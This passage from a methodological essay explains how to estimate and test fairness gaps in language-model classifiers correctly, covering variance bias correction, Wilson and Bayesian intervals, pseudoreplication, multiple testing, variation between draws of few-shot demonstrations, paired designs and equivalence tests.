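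Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common summaries of group differences have this upward bias, and showed by simulation that others do too. They suggest measuring the variance of the rates between groups instead, because its bias is simple to correct. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so the researcher can estimate that mean and subtract it, counting a negative result as zero. For two groups, the corrected variance is (gap² − SE²)/2, where SE is the standard error of the gap. In the depression data this is (0.0049 − 0.0168)/2, which is negative, so the corrected estimate of the difference between women and men is zero.

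A confidence interval needs a further correction. Confidence intervals are commonly calculated with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed data and recalculates the result each time. The observed rates already contain chance variation, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally well-served groups averaging 50 people each. Even with the simple correction, the 95% bootstrap intervals excluded the true variance of zero in all 1,000 runs. When they also corrected for the variation added by resampling, the intervals contained the true value in more than 99% of runs. When the groups did differ, the share of intervals containing the true value rose from 60–68% with the simple correction to 93–95% with the second.

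American Indian and Eskimo people make up 0.9% of the test set in the census income data. For a conventional classifier trained on this data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero for both.

### Which interval should a study report?

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors treats the measured rate as normally distributed, an approximation that the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies only for larger samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using this interval for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

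They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself:

|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that, before any data are seen, all true rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After the classifier finds s of n positives, the distribution for the true rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

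The next table shows the results of all four methods for a model that finds 14 of 19 depressed men, a TPR of 0.74. The last column shows their results for a perfect score in a group of three.

| Method | 14 of 19 found | 3 of 3 found |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.54 to 0.93 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Bootstrap | 0.53 to 0.89 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.51 to 0.88 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| Bayesian | 0.51 to 0.88 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

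With 19 people, the methods differ by a few points. With three, the normal and bootstrap intervals shrink to a single value, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval for 0 of 3 runs from 0 to 0.56. Junias and colleagues similarly report a TPR of 0.0000 ± 0.0000 for the original Mental-RoBERTa on Hispanic participants, where the second number measures variation between repeated evaluations.

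However, a better method doesn't make a small sample more informative. For the difference in TPR between women and men in the depression data, an interval built from the two Wilson intervals also runs from −0.18 to 0.32, and the Bayesian interval is almost the same. The Bayesian calculation also gives a probability of about 70% that the model's TPR is higher for women.

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) uses a more cautious method based on Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value without assuming a normal distribution. With this method, a researcher would need 11,903 test cases to claim with 95% confidence that a measured accuracy gap of 5 points between two groups of equal size was real. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for testing gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, had 3,160 test cases.

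Much of that figure comes from assuming the largest possible variance. If the model were wrong about a quarter of the time, the same formula would require about 3,050 cases. The intervals are also wider than necessary. They contained the true value in every test Ethayarajh ran, even with 100 cases, whereas 95% intervals should miss it about one time in twenty. They also don't correct for the upward bias of absolute gaps.

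All these methods can be too optimistic when test cases are related, such as several hospital visits by one patient. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a standard correction from survey research. If each source supplies m cases and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same source, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

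On a set of mathematics problems where ρ was 0.74, scores on 100 problems made from 10 templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems made from 100 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. If a researcher cut each of 19 depressed men's interviews into ten pieces and counted the pieces as 190 separate cases, the same correlation would give a design effect of 7.7, and the pieces would carry about as much information as 25 independent cases.

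### Small groups in published studies

Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, 2023) measured how much gender gaps vary between samples of the same data. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a small language model on each sample to predict people's occupations. With 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, the true positive rate for surgeons was usually lower for women, but in some samples it was lower for men.

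Of the 10,000 biographies in a sample, 3,000 went into the test set, and only about 15 of those described women who worked as surgeons. With so few, the standard error of the women's true positive rate is about 0.12. Each sample also produced a new model, so some of the instability came from training on less data, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of having so few women surgeons in the test set.

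Jourdan and colleagues suggest using the demographic parity gap for small samples because it varied less, though they caution against choosing a measure only because it is stable. The gap varied less partly because few people of either gender are surgeons, so the model rarely predicts that occupation and its prediction rates for men and women both stay close to zero.

Small samples can also hide real gaps. In *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026) reviewed 52 studies of language models that grade or comment on the work of second-language learners. Nine compared subgroups of learners, with a median of 34 people per group. Two of the four studies that looked for biased scoring found no significant difference. One study estimated its power at below 0.40 for several nonsignificant results, and Alghamdi and Alghizzi conclude that such results can't count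 as evidence of fairness. If all 34 people in each group were real positives, a study comparing TPRs would need a true gap of about 0.29 to have 80% power.

Fairness verdicts based on small groups can change for trivial reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested whether fairness audits of a model gave the same result when it ran with different numerical settings. The pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the 95% interval contained the pass mark of 0.05, and in none of the other 43. One comparison of true positive rates by race used 43 positive hospital visits by 38 patients in one group and 31 visits by 24 patients in the other.

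A gap can also be misleading when the groups are tested on different kinds of cases, and a larger sample would not fix that. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on hate speech detection across seven groups, with no examples in the prompt. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups.

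Wang and Song then compared 96 harmless sentences that were identical except for the group they named. The model's FPR for Black people was now 3.6 points above the average for the other groups (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), a difference of three or four sentences. Even this remaining gap is uncertain, because there were 28 such comparisons across seven groups and four models, and one or two of their intervals would exclude zero by chance.

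Another model, Hy4 Preview, still showed a gap after matching. On 325 hateful sentences, it missed hate against women 8.3 points more often than hate in the same statements about other groups (interval 5.4 to 11.2). Matching made the estimate fairer and more precise, because differences in difficulty between sentences cancelled out. Researchers can't match clinical interviews this closely, because no two participants give the same answers.

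## How can a study tell an effect of the number of examples from chance?

A study needs many people and many draws of demonstrations, because each contributes its own error and more of one cannot make up for too few of the other. Published tests often count other things instead, such as repeated trials on the same people (Junias and colleagues) or computer-generated resamples (Aguirre and colleagues). In the depression study, the change in the gender gap in true positive rates (TPRs) between one and five demonstrations is small enough that the draws alone could explain it, but the fall in balanced accuracy with the guided prompts is too large for that. A better experiment would test the same people at every number of demonstrations and analyse how each person's label changes.

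### People, draws and random output

A measured TPR gap depends on which people the researcher tested and which demonstrations the researcher drew. It can also change if the researcher repeats the same experiment, because language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability.

Suppose each group has n real positives and the model classifies each of them once with every one of D draws. The variance of the measured gap is then roughly

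Var(gap) = 2P/n + S/D + 2E/(nD)

P is the variance between people, since some positives are easier to find than others whichever demonstrations are used. S is the variance in how the gap changes from one draw of demonstrations to another, since some sets favour one group. E covers the remaining variance, which comes from the effect of a particular draw on a particular person's classification and from randomness in the output. The P term shrinks only with more people, the S term only with more draws, and the E term with either.

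This is a simplified version of a formula in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which treats both test items and prompt wordings as samples from a larger population. The next table gives the standard error of the gap for invented but plausible values (P = 0.10, S = 0.005 and E = 0.08, which suit a TPR of about 0.75).

| Real positives per group | 1 draw | 20 draws | 1,000 draws |
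|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Running more trials cannot bring the standard error below 0.10 when each group has 20 positives, and adding people cannot bring it below 0.07 when the study uses a single draw.

Running the same prompt again reduces only the random part of E. A new draw also produces new output, so it reduces that part too, and an experimenter with a fixed budget should usually choose new draws over repeats. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a test where the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Messing found a similar limit in practice on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question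 three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following the formula with the same budget.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens, doesn't solve the problem of chance variation, even if the model always gives its most probable answer. Miller shows that this can turn random variation within questions into fixed variation between them, which repeating the questions cannot remove. In one of his examples, it triples the minimum variance. If the answer is a single token, it is better to record the probability of each label, which removes the output randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

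The depression study's figures suggest that the draws of demonstrations themselves affected the TPR. If no draw made the model more or less likely to label people depressed in general, each person's label would vary from trial to trial independently of the others'. With the unguided prompt and one demonstration, the standard deviation of the women's TPR between trials could then be at most √(0.81 × 0.19 / 23) = 0.08, but the published value is 0.10. The published values exceed the corresponding limits for both genders in all nine settings, assuming that the model classified all 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men. The excess implies that the draws alone gave the TPR a standard deviation of at least 0.08 for women and 0.06 for men, averaged over the settings.

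### The same test with five different examples

Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a result can depend on which examples are in the prompt. In their full NExT-QA test, they tried five different one-example prompts and five four-example prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that the grading model accepted. Ahmad and colleagues call this percentage accuracy, although they don't compare the grading model's verdicts with human ones.

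| Set | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 58.7 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 58.4 | 82.2 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
| Average | 61.0 | 61.3 |

Without examples the rate was 55.1%. A researcher who tried only the first set would have reported that one example adds 16.1 points, and a researcher who tried only the fourth would have reported a loss of 2.1. The average gain over the five is 5.9 points. The one-example results have a standard deviation of 6.81, so the test statistic is

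t = 5.88 / (6.81 / √5) = 1.93

which gives p = 0.126. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.6 to 14.3 points.

The first set, which had the largest gain, was the one Ahmad and colleagues had used in their pilot. Researchers are more likely to follow up a promising pilot, so a lucky first draw is a common reason that an effect starts large and then shrinks. On MSVD-QA, the other question collection, the first set lowered the acceptance rate by 4.6 points, and the five sets lowered it by an average of 3.4 points.

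The table also shows how much a comparison of shot counts can depend on one set of examples. Going from one example to four raises the average by 0.3 points with all the sets included. Ahmad and colleagues leave the third four-example set out of their average because three of its four examples were acceptances, which made the model much more lenient. Excluding that set is defensible, but it turns the rise into a fall of 5.0 points. The sets in the two columns are also unrelated, so each comparison changes the examples as well as their number.

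Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four draws. Four draws are enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure most effects. With a standard deviation of 6.8 points, they would reliably detect only a difference of 9.5 points or more from a zero-shot prompt. This calculation uses 80% power, like the one for people, and ignores the extra uncertainty of estimating a standard deviation from four results. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 15 draws, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 90.

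### Counting trials as if they were people

Junias and colleagues used t-tests to compare women with men. Each test compared 20 results for women with 20 for men, one of each from every trial, and therefore has 38 degrees of freedom (40 observations minus the two averages calculated from them). With the unguided prompt and one demonstration, the TPRs had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.13 between trials, so the standard error of the gap is

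√((0.10² + 0.13²) / 20) = 0.037

With people as the unit, it is about 0.13, or three and a half times as large.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science students, calls this error pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. Its rule for research on people is to count each person as one unit, however many results that person contributes. Here, all 40 observations come from the same 42 depressed participants.

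In the trial-based test, the researcher decides how many trials to run, and running more can make the same gap statistically significant. At 20 trials, the TPR gap of 0.07 had a p-value of 0.070. If the averages and spreads had stayed the same, 24 trials would have brought the p-value below 0.05, and 1,000 would have produced a t of about 13, without interviewing anyone new. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules for classifiers, demonstrates this effect with a deliberately flawed analysis. Counting 90 related pairs of results as independent overstated the sample size about tenfold and made differences significant that were not significant in the proper analysis.

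A test across trials checks only whether the gap between these particular women and men would persist with new demonstrations. That may be enough for an organisation that wants to compare prompts on a fixed set of cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction for tests of AI systems in general. As the news site ExecutiveGov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that a model is fair to women is likewise about a wider population than the women in the test set.

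Even for the narrower question, a paired test would be better than the published one, because women and men were classified with the same demonstrations in each trial. A draw that raises one group's TPR probably raises the other's, and a paired test removes that shared movement by using the difference within each trial. If the correlation between the two TPRs were 0.5, the standard error would fall from 0.037 to 0.026, and t would rise from 1.87 to about 2.6. The published test is therefore probably too strict for conclusions about the people in the study and much too lenient for conclusions about anyone else.

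The comparison by race has the same fault. Its analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether several averages differ, treats 60 results from three groups as independent.

### Counting resamples as observations

Aguirre and colleagues made a similar mistake when they tested whether a model was fair. For each demographic group, they drew 100 bootstrap samples and calculated the TPR in each. They then ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the values to assess whether the groups could come from the same distribution. In this test, they treated each group's 100 resampled TPRs as separate observations.

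The spread of bootstrap results is an estimate of the standard error. A test that treats each resample as an independent observation divides that spread by the square root of the number of resamples, so with 100 resamples the error comes out ten times too small. Suppose a model finds 75% of 500 positives in one group and 76% of 500 in another. The standard error of the difference is 0.027, which gives a p-value of about 0.7. Running the Kruskal-Wallis test on 100 resamples per group would typically give a p-value of about 0.0003. Even if the two groups had the same true positive rate in reality, this procedure would classify the model as unfair about 84% of the time.

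Their results for offensive posts fit this calculation. Only two of the 72 combinations of model and selection method passed as fair. Both used UL2 and had a rounded fairness score of 100.0 and an F1 below that of random guessing. Two other combinations with fairness scores of 99.1 failed. The test affected only these verdicts, not the TPR gaps.

A correct bootstrap would resample the people, recalculate the gap each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. More resamples would estimate that range more precisely but would not narrow it. The range would still reflect only the variation due to which people were sampled, which can leave out a large part of the error. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech model six times, changing only the random seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, results varied 2.7 times as widely between training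 runs as the bootstrap interval from a single run would suggest. Similarly, a study with one draw of demonstrations can't measure how much its results would vary between draws.

### Thirty-six tests in one table

The gender results of Junias and colleagues cover nine settings and four metrics: TPR, precision, F1 and balanced accuracy. That makes 36 significance tests. If no real differences existed, each would still have a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about two false alarms would be normal. With independent tests, the chance of at least one would be

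1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

Tests on the same people are related, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but doesn't solve the problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests gave a false alarm in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% if the tests had been independent.

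The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It reduced false alarms in the simulation to 4%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after either method.

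In the depression study, 26 of the 36 differences are significant before the correction, and all but one remain significant after it. The exception is the balanced accuracy gap with the guided prompt and five demonstrations (p = 0.049 before correction). Using the wrong unit is a much bigger problem for this table than the number of tests.

Half of the 36 tests are also weak evidence about errors, because they compare precision or F1, which depend on how common depression is in each group. If the model had a TPR of 0.78 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.30 for everyone, precision would be about 0.60 for women and 0.44 for men, because a larger share of the women were depressed. All 18 precision and F1 tests were significant, but none of the nine TPR tests were.

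### Did one and five demonstrations give different results?

None of the 36 tests compares shot counts. Junias and colleagues infer an effect from whether the gap was significant in each setting, but a gap can be significant in one setting and not in another even when the two gaps hardly differ. To show an effect, a study needs to test the difference between the gaps directly.

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate an approximate 95% confidence interval. The next table shows the change from one demonstration to five, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors calculated across trials. The TPR gap is women's true positive rate minus men's, so a negative change means women's rate fell relative to men's.

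| Prompt | Change in TPR gap | Change in balanced accuracy, women | Change in balanced accuracy, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.05 ± 0.11 | −0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.03 |
| Guided | 0.00 ± 0.09 | −0.09 ± 0.04 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Guided, ethical framing | −0.04 ± 0.10 | −0.08 ± 0.04 | −0.05 ± 0.04 |

No change in the TPR gap exceeds its margin for variation between trials, even though this method ignores the uncertainty about how results would differ for other people. The margins assume that women's and men's TPRs vary independently between trials. With a correlation of 0.5, the first margin would shrink from 0.11 to 0.08, which is still larger than the change. The gap narrowed from 0.07 to 0.02 with the unguided prompt, but this could therefore be due to the particular demonstrations used.

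The falls in balanced accuracy with the guided prompts are harder to attribute to chance, because three of the four remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the table's nine comparisons. The model probably did become worse at classifying these participants when those prompts went from one demonstration to five. It is less certain that the number of demonstrations caused the fall, since the label balance may have changed too.

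### Following the same people through every prompt

A sounder experiment would first set aside a pool of labelled cases to use as examples, then test the model on all the remaining cases with each number of examples. If the test set changes along with the prompt, a change in the mix of people tested can look like an effect of the examples.

The sets of examples should be nested, so that each longer prompt contains the examples in the shorter ones. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) describes an experiment with nested prompts and three random seeds. Three seeds are too few to estimate how much results vary between draws of examples. Nesting doesn't keep the mix of groups and labels constant, so the experimenter still has to balance it.

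The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Few-Shot Fairness Evaluation* points out that testing every possible set of examples is infeasible. A pool of 100 cases contains about 75 million different sets of five, even ignoring order. The experimenter therefore has to test a random sample, and 20 or more draws would be a reasonable start. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* notes that if the model answers each case only once per set, the spread of results between sets also includes randomness in the model's output.

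Brown and colleagues chose new examples for every test case when they evaluated GPT-3. With this method, the error from randomly drawing examples shrinks as the test set grows, so the method is efficient for estimating average performance. But an organisation that screens applicants will probably use one fixed prompt for all of them, and this method can't show how much the gap varies between fixed prompts.

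#### Paired differences

Because the same people appear at every shot count, a study can compare the predictions for each person. For a real positive, the change is +1 if the model classifies the person correctly only with the longer prompt, −1 if it does so only with the shorter one, and 0 otherwise. The average change within a group is the change in its TPR, and the difference between the groups' averages is the change in the gap. The gap should keep its sign, because otherwise a shift from favouring men to favouring women could look like no change.

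Pairing removes much of the variation between people, since someone who is easy to classify is usually easy with either prompt. Suppose that each group has 200 real positives and that, with one draw, the longer prompt newly finds 6% of them and newly misses 4%. The variance of the individual changes is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error of the change in the gap is

√(2 × 0.0996 / 200) = 0.032

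It would be 0.061 with different people at each shot count and TPRs near 0.75. Pairing lowers it here almost as much as testing four times as many people would. Pairing can't help with the gap at a single shot count, because that gap compares women with men, who are different people.

Repeated trials are more useful for these paired comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from the model's varying answers. Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger when two models answer the same questions, but calls confidence intervals based on it alone incorrect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test that used the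 average of many answers to each problem. These results concern accuracy, and researchers would need to check whether they hold for changes in group gaps.

#### A model with random effects

Averages are enough when every person has a result for every draw. A mixed-effects model uses all the individual labels and can cope with missing ones. For the real positives, a simple version is

log odds(positive label) = a(k) + b(k) × G + person + draw

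where G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The term a(k) is the first group's result at shot count k, and b(k) is the difference between the groups. The person and draw terms are random effects: the model treats them as samples from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. The effect of interest is the change in b(k) between shot counts. The people and draws must also be free to respond differently to a longer prompt, or the model will understate the error. A second analysis, of the real negatives, covers false positives.

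*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends such models so that researchers can analyse random variation instead of trying to eliminate it. These models are easy to specify badly. Mandujano Reyes first included random effects for subject areas but not for individual questions, which lost the benefit of pairing and raised the standard error from 0.0130 to 0.0157. The estimates also need to be converted back into rates, because adding the same amount to everyone's log odds can change the TPR gap even if b(k) stays the same.

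To make fewer assumptions, a researcher can resample whole people and whole draws, keeping each one's results together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that appear in several paraphrases. For simpler comparisons, the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered errors and corrects for multiple tests.

#### When can a study claim that there was no effect?

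To claim that the number of demonstrations makes no practical difference, researchers need an equivalence test, not just a p-value above 0.05. Before seeing the results, they choose the largest change they would consider unimportant, such as 0.05 in the TPR gap. They can claim equivalence at the 5% level only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

The depression study would fail this test. With the unguided prompt, the 90% interval for the change from one to five demonstrations runs from −0.14 to 0.04, even with trials as the unit. The data therefore support neither of the paper's conflicting conclusions about whether more demonstrations reduce the gender gap.

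With the paired variance from the example above, a study would need about 680 real positives per group to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.05 when the true change is zero. Accounting for the variation between draws would increase that number.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its equivalence limits in advance and adds two checks that would also work here. One compares two samples from the same model to see whether the method reports a difference where none exists. A researcher studying the number of examples could compare two sets of draws with the same number of examples. The other check tests whether the method can detect a known effect. For this, the researcher could try prompts in which every positive example is a man.

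#### What should the study report?

A study's main results should be the signed changes in the TPR gap and the FPR gap between two shot counts chosen in advance. This gives two main tests, each with a significance threshold of 0.025. The study should also report each group's TPR, FPR and number of real positives and negatives at every shot count, along with the results of individual draws, so that readers can see whether a gap narrowed because one group did worse.

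A study should report parse failures and refusals to classify in the same table, by group and shot count. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) note that audits often discard refusals, which can hide unequal treatment. In *Position*, their paper on fairness evaluation for models that generate text and images, they ask researchers to report refusal rates by group, the number of outputs sampled per prompt, and uncertainty intervals.

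Their experiment is a reason to try more than one set of instructions. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write about men and women who were Christian or Muslim, and counted stereotyped words. The results exceeded a 5% limit for all four groups when the prompt asked the model to continue a story, but for none when it asked for a personnel memo. Averaging over draws of demonstrations would not reveal such a difference.
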